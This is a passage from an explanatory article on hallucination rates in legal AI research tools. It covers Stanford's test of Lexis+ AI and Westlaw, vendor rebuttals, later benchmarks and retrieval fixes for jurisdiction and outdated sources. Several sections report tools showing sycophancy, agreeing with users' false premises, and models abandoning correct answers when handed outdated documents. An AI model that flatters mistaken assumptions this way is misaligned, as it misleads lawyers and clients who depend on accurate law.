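|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Jurisdiction- or time-specific | 70 | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 22 | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 30 | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

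Every system except Lexis+ AI hallucinated somewhat more often on jurisdiction- and time-specific questions than on general research questions. Lexis+ AI's two rates were nearly equal. The researchers had expected trouble with the specific questions because the right answer depends on the court and the date as well as the subject. But the rates for general research questions were also high, and publishers sell the tools mainly for those questions.

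The commercial tools had their largest advantage over GPT-4 on factual recall, where a database can supply the recorded fact. GPT-4 hallucinated on 9 of the 10 questions about authors, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw hallucinated on none. But the two legal tools often failed to answer, with Westlaw giving incomplete answers to 23 of the 30 recall questions and Lexis+ AI to 14.

On false-premise questions, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw were each accurate 73% of the time, their best result for any question type. GPT-4 reached 91% without retrieving any documents. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 20 of the 22 questions, which explains its low hallucination rate.

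The sample is too small to show that retrieval made the tools worse at rejecting false premises. GPT-4's 9% error rate comes from 2 errors in 22 questions, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 28% (95% confidence interval, Wilson method). Westlaw made 5 errors in 22, which gives an interval of about 10% to 43%, and the two ranges overlap widely. Estimating a rate near 9% to within five percentage points would take about 130 questions of this type, and someone would have to grade every answer by hand.

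The overall hallucination rates are more certain than the rates for individual question types because they draw on all 202 questions. The interval is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 39% for Westlaw, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

Results can vary more within a question type than between types. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of the 20 questions about well-established rules but on 8 of the 20 about how one court decision treated another. Both kinds count as general legal research, so the 20% average is too high for the first and too low for the second. A buyer who expects to ask mostly one kind of question should test that kind separately.

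### Why the tools made different errors

Magesh and colleagues also compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool listed, and sorted the causes into four categories. Naive retrieval means the search missed the most relevant sources available. Inapplicable authority means the tool relied on a source that does not govern the question, for example because it comes from the wrong court or a later case has overruled it. A reasoning error is a basic mistake in reading or logic, often made with a suitable source at hand. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken assumption. One answer can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

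| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's own hallucinations, and Westlaw had almost twice as many as Lexis+ AI, so approximate counts are easier to compare. Naive retrieval contributed to about 16 hallucinations for Lexis+ AI and 13 for Westlaw, and inapplicable authority to about 13 and 15, which means the two searches failed about equally often. Reasoning errors explain most of the difference, contributing to about 10 hallucinations for Lexis+ AI and 40 for Westlaw. The researchers note that Westlaw's search results often seemed relevant and helpful, but the model did not always reason correctly from them.

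The causes given for these errors are informed guesses, because the tools list the documents they found but do not show which passages the model received. If a listed document contains a sentence that would have corrected the answer, the model may have misread that sentence or never received it.

Many of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete because it draws on a narrow collection of documents. It did not completely answer any of the 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision treated another, a subject its how-to guides would contain little about.

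### Longer answers contain more errors

Answer length is another difference. Leaving out refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Because one false statement makes the whole answer a hallucination, a longer answer has more chances to fail. If each claim has the same probability p of being wrong, and errors occur independently, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

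P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an assumed error rate of 2% per claim, 10 claims give an 18% chance of at least one error and 20 claims give 33%. These figures are close to the hallucination rates for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, but Westlaw's answers were only 1.6 times as long as Lexis+ AI's. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 21% hallucination rate among complete answers would imply about 31% for Westlaw. Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length might account for a little under half of the gap. Length does not explain the 46% rate for Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers.

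Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured both quantities directly. They split answers into individual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it. Their eight systems combine either keyword search or embedding search with one of four language models. The questions concern the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a national civil code in French. The last column below applies the formula to their averages.

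| System and questions | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one | Formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, embedding search, GDPR | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 19% |
| GPT-4, keyword search, GDPR | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 33% |
| GPT-5, keyword search, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B, keyword search, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% | 70% |

The two GPT-4 systems were equally reliable per claim, but the one that wrote twice as many claims hallucinated in 31% of its answers, compared with 20% for the other. GPT-5 with keyword search made half as many errors per claim as GPT-4 with embedding search, but it wrote so much more that the same share of its answers contained an error.

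For the small Llama model, the formula predicts far too many bad answers because the model's errors were not independent. Of its 77 answers with a hallucinated claim, 44 had two or more. One misleading passage can cause several errors in the same answer, so the same number of errors affects fewer answers.

Dahn, of Thomson Reuters, objects to counting answers as either right or wrong, because this treats a long, useful answer with one minor error the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. That objection is reasonable when comparing tools, but longer answers also take longer to check for a lawyer who has to verify every claim before using it. Publishing error rates per claim as well as per answer would help both people comparing tools and lawyers checking answers.

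### The vendors' objections

The study's first version, which Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) announced on May 23, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the team tested only Ask Practical Law AI from that company. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported criticism that the study compared unlike products. Thomson Reuters said that Practical Law was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and that the Westlaw tool was the right one for that research.

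LexisNexis used the comparison in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* put the tool's accuracy at more than three times that of the Thomson Reuters product. Lexis+ AI was about 1.5 times as accurate as Westlaw's main tool.

Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers added the Westlaw tool within days. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool hallucinated about twice as often as its LexisNexis rival. This was a worse result for Thomson Reuters than the original comparison.

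In his reply for Thomson Reuters, Dahn said the company's own tests showed accuracy of about 90%. Those tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested the Stanford error rate was higher partly because the study included question types that the company rarely or never saw from customers.

Unusual question types probably don't explain Westlaw's 33% hallucination rate in the study. The types most likely to be unusual are false-premise and factual-recall questions, since few lawyers ask about absurd propositions or need an AI tool to look up a year. Excluding them from the study's counts raises the rate to 37%, because Westlaw did worse on the ordinary types. No mix of the four types would bring the rate below 17%, Westlaw's rate on factual recall. The questions within each type may still be harder than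 those customers ask. Dahn's reply also doesn't define accuracy, so the two tests might grade an answer with a misplaced citation differently. Thomson Reuters could resolve these uncertainties by publishing its questions and grades.

Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are not a typical sample. They chose difficult ones because lawyers most need research when the law is unsettled, and because the vendors had claimed that retrieval solved the hallucination problem. Only the vendors know what customers ask. The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% are therefore evidence against those claims, but they do not estimate how often an ordinary query goes wrong.

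LexisNexis objected that the researchers had tested an old version. It told LawNext that an upgrade released in late April 2024 addressed many of the issues, and that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate. The study says its results do not cover the upgrade, and that Lexis+ AI's answers were changing even during the test. The objection is stronger now because, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out, the study predates both LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the CoCounsel version that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. Neither LexisNexis's objection nor the LLRX article came with a public test that others could repeat.

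### Estimating the errors that retrieval introduced

The study's main limitation for measuring introduced errors is that nobody ran the three tools without retrieval, so GPT-4 is only a substitute for that test. LexisNexis had published few technical details about its system, which makes it hard to judge whether GPT-4 is a good substitute there. The Westlaw tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so the substitute is at least plausible for that tool, and the appendix allows a rough calculation.

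If closed-book GPT-4 behaved exactly as the Westlaw tool would have without documents, at least 18 of Westlaw's 66 hallucinations would be errors introduced by retrieval. On the 20 questions about well-established rules, GPT-4 hallucinated once and Westlaw nine times, so at least eight of Westlaw's errors would be new, even if it also got GPT-4's one missed question wrong. The same subtraction gives at least seven new errors on issues the Supreme Court had decided, two on absurd propositions and one on reversed holdings.

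The maximum number of new errors is much higher, at 61. This is the sum of the limits for each kind of question. On recent changes in the law, for example, GPT-4 hallucinated on 9 of 11 questions, so at most two of Westlaw's six errors there could be new. But for most kinds of question, GPT-4 got enough right that all of Westlaw's errors could be new. The true number could be anywhere from 18 to 61, a range too wide to be of much practical use.

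The assumption behind both figures is also doubtful, because the researchers used a version of GPT-4 dated April 2024, while the Westlaw tool had launched in November 2023, and the two systems had different instructions. Part of the gap on rule questions may come from Westlaw's style of answering. Still, a gap of nine errors to one on questions that GPT-4 could answer from memory is consistent with retrieval introducing errors. The researchers released half of their questions with the answers and labels, so others could compare the two systems' results on those questions one by one. A firm count of introduced errors would require Thomson Reuters to run its own model with retrieval switched off.

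### Later tests of legal tools

The later tests described here measure other things, and none gives a new hallucination rate for these tools by the Stanford definition. Their results range from reassuring to poor. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the Stanford range of 17% to 33%.

*VLAIR*, by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, is among the more favourable studies of legal research tools. In July 2025, the company collected answers from three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), from ChatGPT with web search, and from lawyers working without generative AI. Law firms supplied the 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. For citation quality, the legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average. On a combined score, all four products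 beat the lawyers, who scored 69%.

Graders gave each answer up to three points, so an accuracy score of 80% could mean that 20% of the answers scored zero or that 60% lost a single point. The questions included instructions on where to look, such as "Search California primary law", which removes some of the risk of a jurisdiction-specific error. Scores still averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction, and ChatGPT was the only participant whose score did not fall.

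Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in Vals AI's results. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. Vals AI allows vendors to withdraw before publication, which probably makes them more willing to take part. As a result, the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

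Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested tools from the two largest vendors. The 1,647 yes-or-no questions were all jurisdiction-specific, each asking whether a particular state's unemployment insurance law contains a particular provision. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. An ordinary RAG system from earlier research scored 66% in the paper's main comparison, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%.

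Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so users would see laws that do not exist. Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its "yes" answers but found only 29% of the provisions, so users would miss most of them.

These scores may be somewhat too low. The reference answers came from a US Department of Labor survey that missed some provisions. Correcting for this raised the score of STARA, a research tool built at Stanford, from 83% to 92%, but the researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial products. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. Some of them had helped develop STARA, so they were not neutral. Still, STARA keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, and its result suggests that much of the problem lies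 in how a system prepares and searches statutes.

Das and colleagues used the same four question types as the Stanford study. Their systems hallucinated in 8% to 48% of answers, depending mostly on the language model. False-premise questions produced high hallucination rates in their hand-written test set, but in the Stanford study the tools answered this type most accurately. Their main benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions and 3 jurisdiction- or time-specific ones, too few to show which types are riskiest.

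*AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a randomised trial in which law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each did six tasks, two under each condition, in random order. Both tools improved the quality of the work. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview added new ones.

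This result favors retrieval, but it measures the work after students had a chance to correct it. It also compares two different products, so it does not show how Vincent AI's model would have done without its documents. Users still report the errors that the Stanford study described. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools often cite real cases that do not support the stated principle.

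*Commit or Abstain?* reports that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

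## Finding documents from the right jurisdiction

A legal rule applies only within its jurisdiction, the place or court system it governs. Similarity search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and usually only a few words of that match concern the jurisdiction. A search can therefore return a clear statement on the right subject from a court that has no authority over the question.

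One question in the test by Magesh and colleagues is whether, in the Sixth Circuit, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The Sixth Circuit covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In an invented example, a system scores two passages by their similarity to this question. A passage from the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, discusses whether an employer must help a disabled worker get to the office, and it scores 0.86. A passage from the Sixth Circuit explains accommodation in general without mentioning commuting, and it scores 0.71. The system ranks the Second Circuit passage first, although the rule in that passage doesn't bind courts in the Sixth Circuit.

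These scores are reasonable measures of resemblance. The Second Circuit passage matches the question on disability, employers, accommodation and commuting, and differs only in the circuit number. If the system keeps five passages and several other circuits have written about commuting, the Sixth Circuit passage may never reach the model. The model could then give an employer in Ohio an accurate summary of the law in New York, which would be the wrong rule for that employer if the two circuits differ.

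### Circuit splits and local rules

The Stanford researchers wrote two sets of questions whose answers depend on jurisdiction. For the 19 circuit-split questions, they took current disagreements between circuits from Bloomberg Law articles and asked for the rule in one named circuit. One question is whether prosecutors in the Sixth Circuit must prove intent when they charge someone with harbouring undocumented immigrants. A legal database contains real opinions on both sides, and often only the name of the circuit shows which ones to use.

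The local-rule questions concern individual federal district courts, which add their own procedural rules to the national Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The researchers asked only about points on which the local and national rules differ. For example, they asked how many days' notice a party in the Southern District of Indiana must give the other parties before serving a subpoena on someone outside the case. Many more documents probably discuss the national rule than the Indiana one, so a search has many more chances to find the wrong rule.

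A retrieval system can give a general rule and leave out a local exception even when both appear in the same document. When researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, the Thomson Reuters tool that searches the company's own guides, it answered that the law can bar a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. The article it cited described a federal ban on possessing guns but explained that the Fifth Circuit had held the ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, after the test. If the software had split the article between those two statements, the model might have received only the general rule. It might also have received both and failed to apply the exception. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model's training data may contain far more text about the broad rule, and that its output may follow that text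 instead of the retrieved passage.

Exceptions can also depend on who is involved. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The deadline is usually 30 days but 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day rule uses a real source on the right subject but gives this user the wrong deadline.

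### Passages without their court

A court opinion normally names the court and the date at the top, but a passage from the middle may say only "we hold that the employer must", which could come from any court in the country. Once the software has split the opinion and turned each passage into its own vector, a passage's vector doesn't identify the court unless the passage mentions it. The text given to the model also lacks these missing details unless the system adds them to the prompt.

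The problem is worse when documents share standard wording. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often a search returns text from the wrong document altogether. They used questions that each concern one particular contract or privacy policy, split the documents into passages of 500 characters, and calculated

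mismatch rate = retrieved passages from the wrong document / all retrieved passages

Among 362 non-disclosure agreements, the mismatch rate was over 95%. These agreements are nearly identical apart from details such as names and dates, and most passages don't contain those details. One question named the company Evelozcity and asked whether its agreement let the other party develop similar information independently, but the search returned the heading of a different company's agreement.

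Some of the mismatches behind the 95% figure may be unavoidable, because a search that returns more passages than the right agreement contains must include some from other agreements. Reuter and colleagues also tested only the search, so the figure doesn't measure how many final answers would be wrong. But a system that receives nineteen passages from other contracts for every one from the right contract is at risk of answering from the wrong one.

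To fix this, they had a language model write a summary of about 150 characters for each document, then added it to the start of each of its passages before computing the vectors. This roughly halved the mismatch rate across the four collections they tested. It also improved precision (the share of retrieved text that was relevant) and recall (the share of relevant text that the search found). For Evelozcity, a summary naming the company and the purpose of the agreement led the search to the right clause.

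The researchers then worked with two legal experts on instructions for more detailed summaries, but these did no better overall. In the Evelozcity example, the expert-guided summary mentioned vehicle prototypes, a five-year term and California law. The search found the right agreement but returned its opening paragraph, which did not answer the question. Reuter and colleagues suggest that a strong description of the document can obscure what is distinctive about each passage. Adding jurisdictions to passages could therefore backfire, since the longer summary included the governing law and still produced a worse result.

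Splitting a statute into passages can separate a subsection from a definition it depends on several pages earlier, or from a heading that limits the whole chapter to certain employers. *StrucChunk* (2026) proposes splitting legal documents at clause boundaries and including the headings above each clause in the passage itself. If a system stores those headings only as metadata (separate fields such as court, date or chapter), it can still filter by them, but they don't affect the similarity scores it computes with an ordinary embedding model.

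### Turning a question into a search

Sometimes a question's wording leads the system to the wrong area of law. The Stanford researchers asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in prosecutions for morally wrongful acts. The tool relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated legal term. The researchers also asked about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004, and Lexis+ AI answered from a case about deadlines in the tax court. The excerpt given to the model may not have mentioned that the case concerned tax, or the model may have ignored this.

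In a third example, Ask Practical Law AI was asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful-death suit over a plane crash. It found documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence, the law on harm caused by carelessness. A lawyer would identify that issue before searching, whereas the tool apparently searched for the procedure mentioned in the question. Magesh and colleagues conclude that finding the right legal documents often requires legal reasoning itself.

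People without legal training make this harder because they describe their problem in everyday words. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, used 1,039 questions that the public had sent to the South Korean government, along with answers from government experts. They counted the laws the experts cited as relevant and searched for them in a collection of 41,389 passages. Keyword search, embedding search and a combination of the two each found no relevant law in the first 200 results for 52% to 56% of the questions. Kim and Lee had removed questions that named a law, which made the test harder, but people who already know the law's name have less need for a search system.

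Afane and colleagues cite a similar finding from Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built retrieval tests from legal questions, including questions on housing statutes. Standard search methods struggled when matching a question to the right passage required substantial reasoning. Adding documents to the collection would not help in these cases, because it already contains the right ones.

### Higher and lower courts

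Even when a search finds the right decision, the model can give it too little weight. Lexis+ AI was asked what an employee in the Eleventh Circuit must prove about an employer's motive when claiming retaliation under the Family and Medical Leave Act. It replied that the circuit had not definitively ruled. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.*, which applied a stricter "but-for" test, and set against it two older district court rulings, from 2019 and 2020, that used a looser one. *Lapham* was the Eleventh Circuit's own most recent decision, and it controlled the question over the lower courts' rulings.

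All three opinions match the question well, but their similarity scores don't show which court outranks the others. A model that receives the opinions as a plain list may give them equal weight and report that the courts disagree. This error is easy to miss because the answer sounds cautious, but it misleads a lawyer deciding whether to bring a claim as much as a wrong rule would.

Lexis+ AI also confused the roles of different courts. It cited a Nevada district court opinion for the standard that appeals courts use when they change an award of lawyers' fees, but the opinion described the standard that trial courts use to grant such fees. A label naming the court would not necessarily have prevented this mistake, since the model also had to identify which court's task the passage described.

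### Distracting passages

Researchers call a passage distracting if it looks relevant but does not help answer the question. Magesh and colleagues cite experiments by Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) and others in which such passages made answers to general questions worse. Kim and Lee cite the same Cuconasu work as finding that some added "noise" can improve accuracy. The two findings are compatible if the type of noise matters. For a question about disability law, a passage about football is easy to ignore, but the Second Circuit passage on commuting looks like the answer.

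Kim and Lee tested whether better retrieval led to better answers in their Korean collection. They combined three search methods, two rerankers and two language models into 12 systems. Each system retrieved 200 passages, reranked them, and gave the top 20 to either GPT-4o or EXAONE-3.5, a model optimised for Korean. For each question, Kim and Lee measured recall among the 200 passages and the ranking quality of the top 20, which is higher when more of the relevant laws appear near the top. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the expert's.

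In one system that used embedding search, a specially trained reranker and GPT-4o, answers were worse for questions with higher recall. At the same ranking score, 0.1 higher recall went with about 12% lower odds of a correct answer, while at the same recall, a 0.1 higher ranking score went with about 18% higher odds. Kim and Lee call the recall result a paradox and blame information overload.

The evidence that higher recall does harm is weak. The effect was statistically significant in only 3 of the 12 systems. Kim and Lee tested three measures of answer quality for each system, and 4 of these 36 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The overload explanation is also doubtful because the model received 20 passages whether recall was high or low. Among questions with the same ranking score, those with higher recall may simply be the ones for which the search found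 the right laws but the reranker left them below the top 20. Kim and Lee describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

The evidence that ranking matters is stronger, at least for GPT-4o. Better ranking was associated with significantly fewer incorrect answers in all six systems that used GPT-4o. A developer who can improve only one stage may therefore gain more from reranking than from a longer list of candidates, provided the list includes the right law.

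Documents still helped overall. With them, GPT-4o's share of correct answers rose from 10.4% to 12.5–13.8%, and its share of incorrect answers fell from 48.5% to 41–43%. EXAONE's share of incorrect answers fell much further, from 58.6% to 24–28%, but most of that drop was matched by a rise in inconclusive results, where GPT-4o changed its verdict when it saw the two answers in the opposite order.

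When GPT-4o judged its own incorrect answers, it also attributed only 26% to 28% of them to retrieval and more than 70% to misreading the law. This split is hard to trust because the judge had the question and the two answers but not the retrieved passages, and the search had found no relevant law for more than half of the questions.

### One question in different words

Two users can ask the same question in different words and receive different documents. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Hallucinations* with keyword search over Wikipedia. They used software to write 10 paraphrases of each item in two sets of factual tests, then counted the items for which at least one paraphrase retrieved a different document.

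The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct are typical. On Wiki-FACTOR, the retrieved document changed for 27% of the items the model consistently got right, 45% of those it consistently got wrong, and 73% of those on which its answer varied with the wording. On FEVER, a set of claims to mark as true or false, the document changed for about 90% of items in every group, so the link with unstable answers was much weaker.

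For one Wiki-FACTOR item about a boxer, the model answered most paraphrases correctly when it had no documents. With retrieval, some paraphrases brought up unrelated documents, and the model sometimes chose a wrong answer. The probability that two paraphrases produced the same answer fell from 82% to 49%. Retrieval introduced the error wherever an answer changed from right to wrong, and a test with only one wording could have missed it.

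Retrieval reduced errors overall in this study too. Its models are small or old by current standards, and nobody checked that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, so the percentages may not carry over to a legal database. A developer can quickly run a similar test on a legal database by asking about "difficulties commuting", "trouble getting to work" and "travel to the workplace" in the Sixth Circuit, and checking whether decisions from the same court come back each time.

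### Tests across many states

A test of jurisdiction can also keep a question's wording fixed and change only the place. *LaborBench*, the source of the 1,647 questions that Afane and colleagues put to Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, does this. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) describes how LaborBench's developers converted US Department of Labor tables into questions. Most tables have 53 rows, covering the 50 states, the District of Columbia and two territories. Each question has a blank for the jurisdiction, so a question about whether claimants may have state income tax withheld from unemployment benefits can be repeated for Ohio, Texas or Maine. A system that gives the same answer for every state will get many of them wrong.

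One set of questions asks whether a state may deduct a person's food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Alabama has a statute that allows this, but Alaska does not. Westlaw's survey tool answered yes for both, citing unrelated sections for Alaska. Lexis+ AI left both states off its list, which was wrong for Alabama. STARA, the Stanford research tool that scored highest in the study, got both right and cited the Alabama statute.

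For these questions, the system had to find a specific provision in the right state's code, so restricting the search to that state would not have been enough. STARA keeps each provision together with its context and has a language model judge whether the provision is relevant. This takes much more computation than comparing vectors, since the model has to read every candidate. Lexis+ AI can survey all states or search up to three, and Afane and colleagues found that the two options sometimes gave different answers for the same state. Overall accuracy was similar, so the narrower search was not clearly safer.

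### Filters and boosts

The most direct remedy for a wrong-court result is a hard filter, which removes every document whose metadata does not match the jurisdiction. A score boost instead adds a bonus to passages from the right jurisdiction and keeps the others as candidates. In the invented commuting example, the Sixth Circuit passage needs a bonus of more than 0.15 to outrank the Second Circuit one. This table adds two more invented passages and compares a filter that keeps only Sixth Circuit decisions with a boost of 0.20 for those decisions.

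| Passage | Original score | With boost | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit, disability and commuting | 0.86 | 0.86 | Removed |
| Sixth Circuit, accommodation in general | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Supreme Court, accommodation in general | 0.70 | 0.70 | Removed |
| Sixth Circuit, tax treatment of commuting costs | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Both methods put the right passage first, but both also mishandle other documents. The filter removes a Supreme Court decision that binds the Sixth Circuit. It would also remove the Americans with Disabilities Act if the database labels federal statutes by country and not by circuit. The boost ranks an irrelevant tax case above the only passage about disability and commuting. A smaller boost would avoid that here, but the right size varies by question, so a developer has to tune it on examples with known answers.

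A better filter follows the hierarchy of courts. For this question, it would keep federal statutes and regulations, Supreme Court decisions and Sixth Circuit decisions. For a question of Ohio contract law, it would need Ohio Supreme Court decisions instead, even if the dispute is in a federal court. Someone has to write and maintain these rules, which depend on accurate labels. A document with a missing or wrong court label disappears from the results without warning.

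Strict filters can also exclude useful material. If the Sixth Circuit has never decided whether employers must help with commuting, a lawyer would want to read the Second Circuit's decision as persuasive authority. The system can search binding sources first and, if they don't settle the question, search elsewhere and mark those results as persuasive. This requires an extra search and reintroduces some risk that the model will mix the two groups. Afane and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in STARA, which used keyword filters to reduce computing costs but could lose valid provisions.

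A hierarchy filter with a second search is probably the safer default for a system that lawyers use to find binding law, because missing a persuasive case is a smaller problem than presenting the wrong court's rule as binding. Boosts make more sense when the labels are unreliable or the question compares several jurisdictions. The studies described here do not compare the two methods, so a developer should measure both on their own collection.

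### Labels, rewritten questions and asking the user

Adding the court, year and subject to the start of each passage helps with search, and also with writing because the model can read the label. A legal database usually holds the court and year already, so copying them takes little work. Adding a written summary requires one language model call per document and a new index. Labels also take up space in each passage and make passages from the same court look more alike. Reuter and colleagues tested only contracts and privacy policies in English, and many passages still came from the wrong document after they added summaries. Labels are therefore more useful alongside a filter than in place of one. They should also include the date, which matters for finding outdated documents.

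Rewriting the question first can correct a search that matches the wrong words. A language model could turn the airline question into a search for negligence and wrongful death, or translate "trouble getting to work" into "reasonable accommodation" and "commuting". Each rewrite requires another model call, which adds delay. It can also introduce an error, such as dropping "Sixth Circuit" or choosing the wrong legal issue, that affects every later step. Searching with both the original and the rewritten question reduces this risk but returns more passages, including more distracting ones. A developer can preserve the jurisdiction by extracting it separately and passing it to the filter, so the rewrite affects only the subject of the search.

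None of these methods works if the question does not identify a jurisdiction. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give may not realise that the answer depends on the state. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a legal AI system should sometimes ask for a missing fact, or give a narrower answer and state its conditions, instead of either answering confidently or refusing. Here, the system could ask which state the home is in, or give one state's rule and say that it applies only there.

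Asking for the jurisdiction takes the user's time, and a system that asks before every answer will annoy people whose question has the same answer everywhere. The user may also not know which jurisdiction applies. The law of a person's home state does not always govern their contracts, and few people outside the legal profession could name their federal circuit. Users can more easily say where the events took place or where the case is pending, and the system can work out the court from that. The system could instead guess from the user's location, but it should include the guess in the answer so that the user can correct it.

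Taranukhin and Shwartz also recommend testing systems by changing the jurisdiction in the question while keeping the same on-topic source available. For the commuting question, a tester could replace "Sixth" with "Second", keep both passages available, and check whether the answer and citation change. If the system gives the Second Circuit's rule both times, it has matched the subject but ignored the jurisdiction.

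## Checking that a document still applies

A document can come from the right jurisdiction and still give the wrong answer because the rule has changed since it was published. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended that doctors consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which starts in the lining of the urinary tract. The 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for that cancer. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system that retrieves the 2024 edition could steer a patient towards a drug with no confirmed survival benefit and delay a better option.

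The 2024 guideline is genuine, and an answer based on it would match its source exactly. Its publication date shows when the advice began but is little help in judging whether it still applies, because some rules last for decades and others for a few months. The end of a rule usually appears in a different document, such as a new guideline, a court decision or a software release note, which the search may not return.

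Similarity search is also poor at telling versions of a document apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose deadline changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions match a question about the deadline almost equally well, so their similarity scores don't indicate which one is current.

### How outdated documents flip right answers

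Ahmed and colleagues measured the harm with 317 reversals, cases in which an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. The reversals come from medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and the policies of online platforms (70). In one legal reversal, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies on unclear statutes.

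Each model first answered the questions alone, then again with a short document stating the old rule, labelled with its year. An answer counted as flipped only if the model had been right without the document. On the medical questions, this neutral document flipped 16 of 53 right answers (30%) for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 of 51 (37%) for Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The instruction turned 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none.

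Many RAG prompts contain a similar instruction because it discourages the model from relying on its training. With an outdated document, relying on its training would have given the right answer.

The next table shows flip rates by subject. In the columns headed "follow", the prompt also called the document the most current one. Qwen's medical figures differ slightly from those above because they cover 50 questions instead of 51.

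| Subject | Qwen 7B, neutral | Qwen 7B, follow | Llama 8B, neutral | Llama 8B, follow | Qwen 72B, follow | Llama 70B, follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36% | 76% | 30% | 66% | 85% | 91% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% | 61% | 35% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% | 25% | 17% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% | 41% | 41% |

The paper's range of 17% to 91% therefore describes models that were told to follow the document. Each rate is based on 37 to 75 questions, so small differences mean little, but the larger models were clearly no safer in medicine.

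The models followed current documents just as readily. When given an up-to-date statement and told to follow it, six open models each answered 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions correctly. They corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without the document. The researchers ran this comparison only in medicine.

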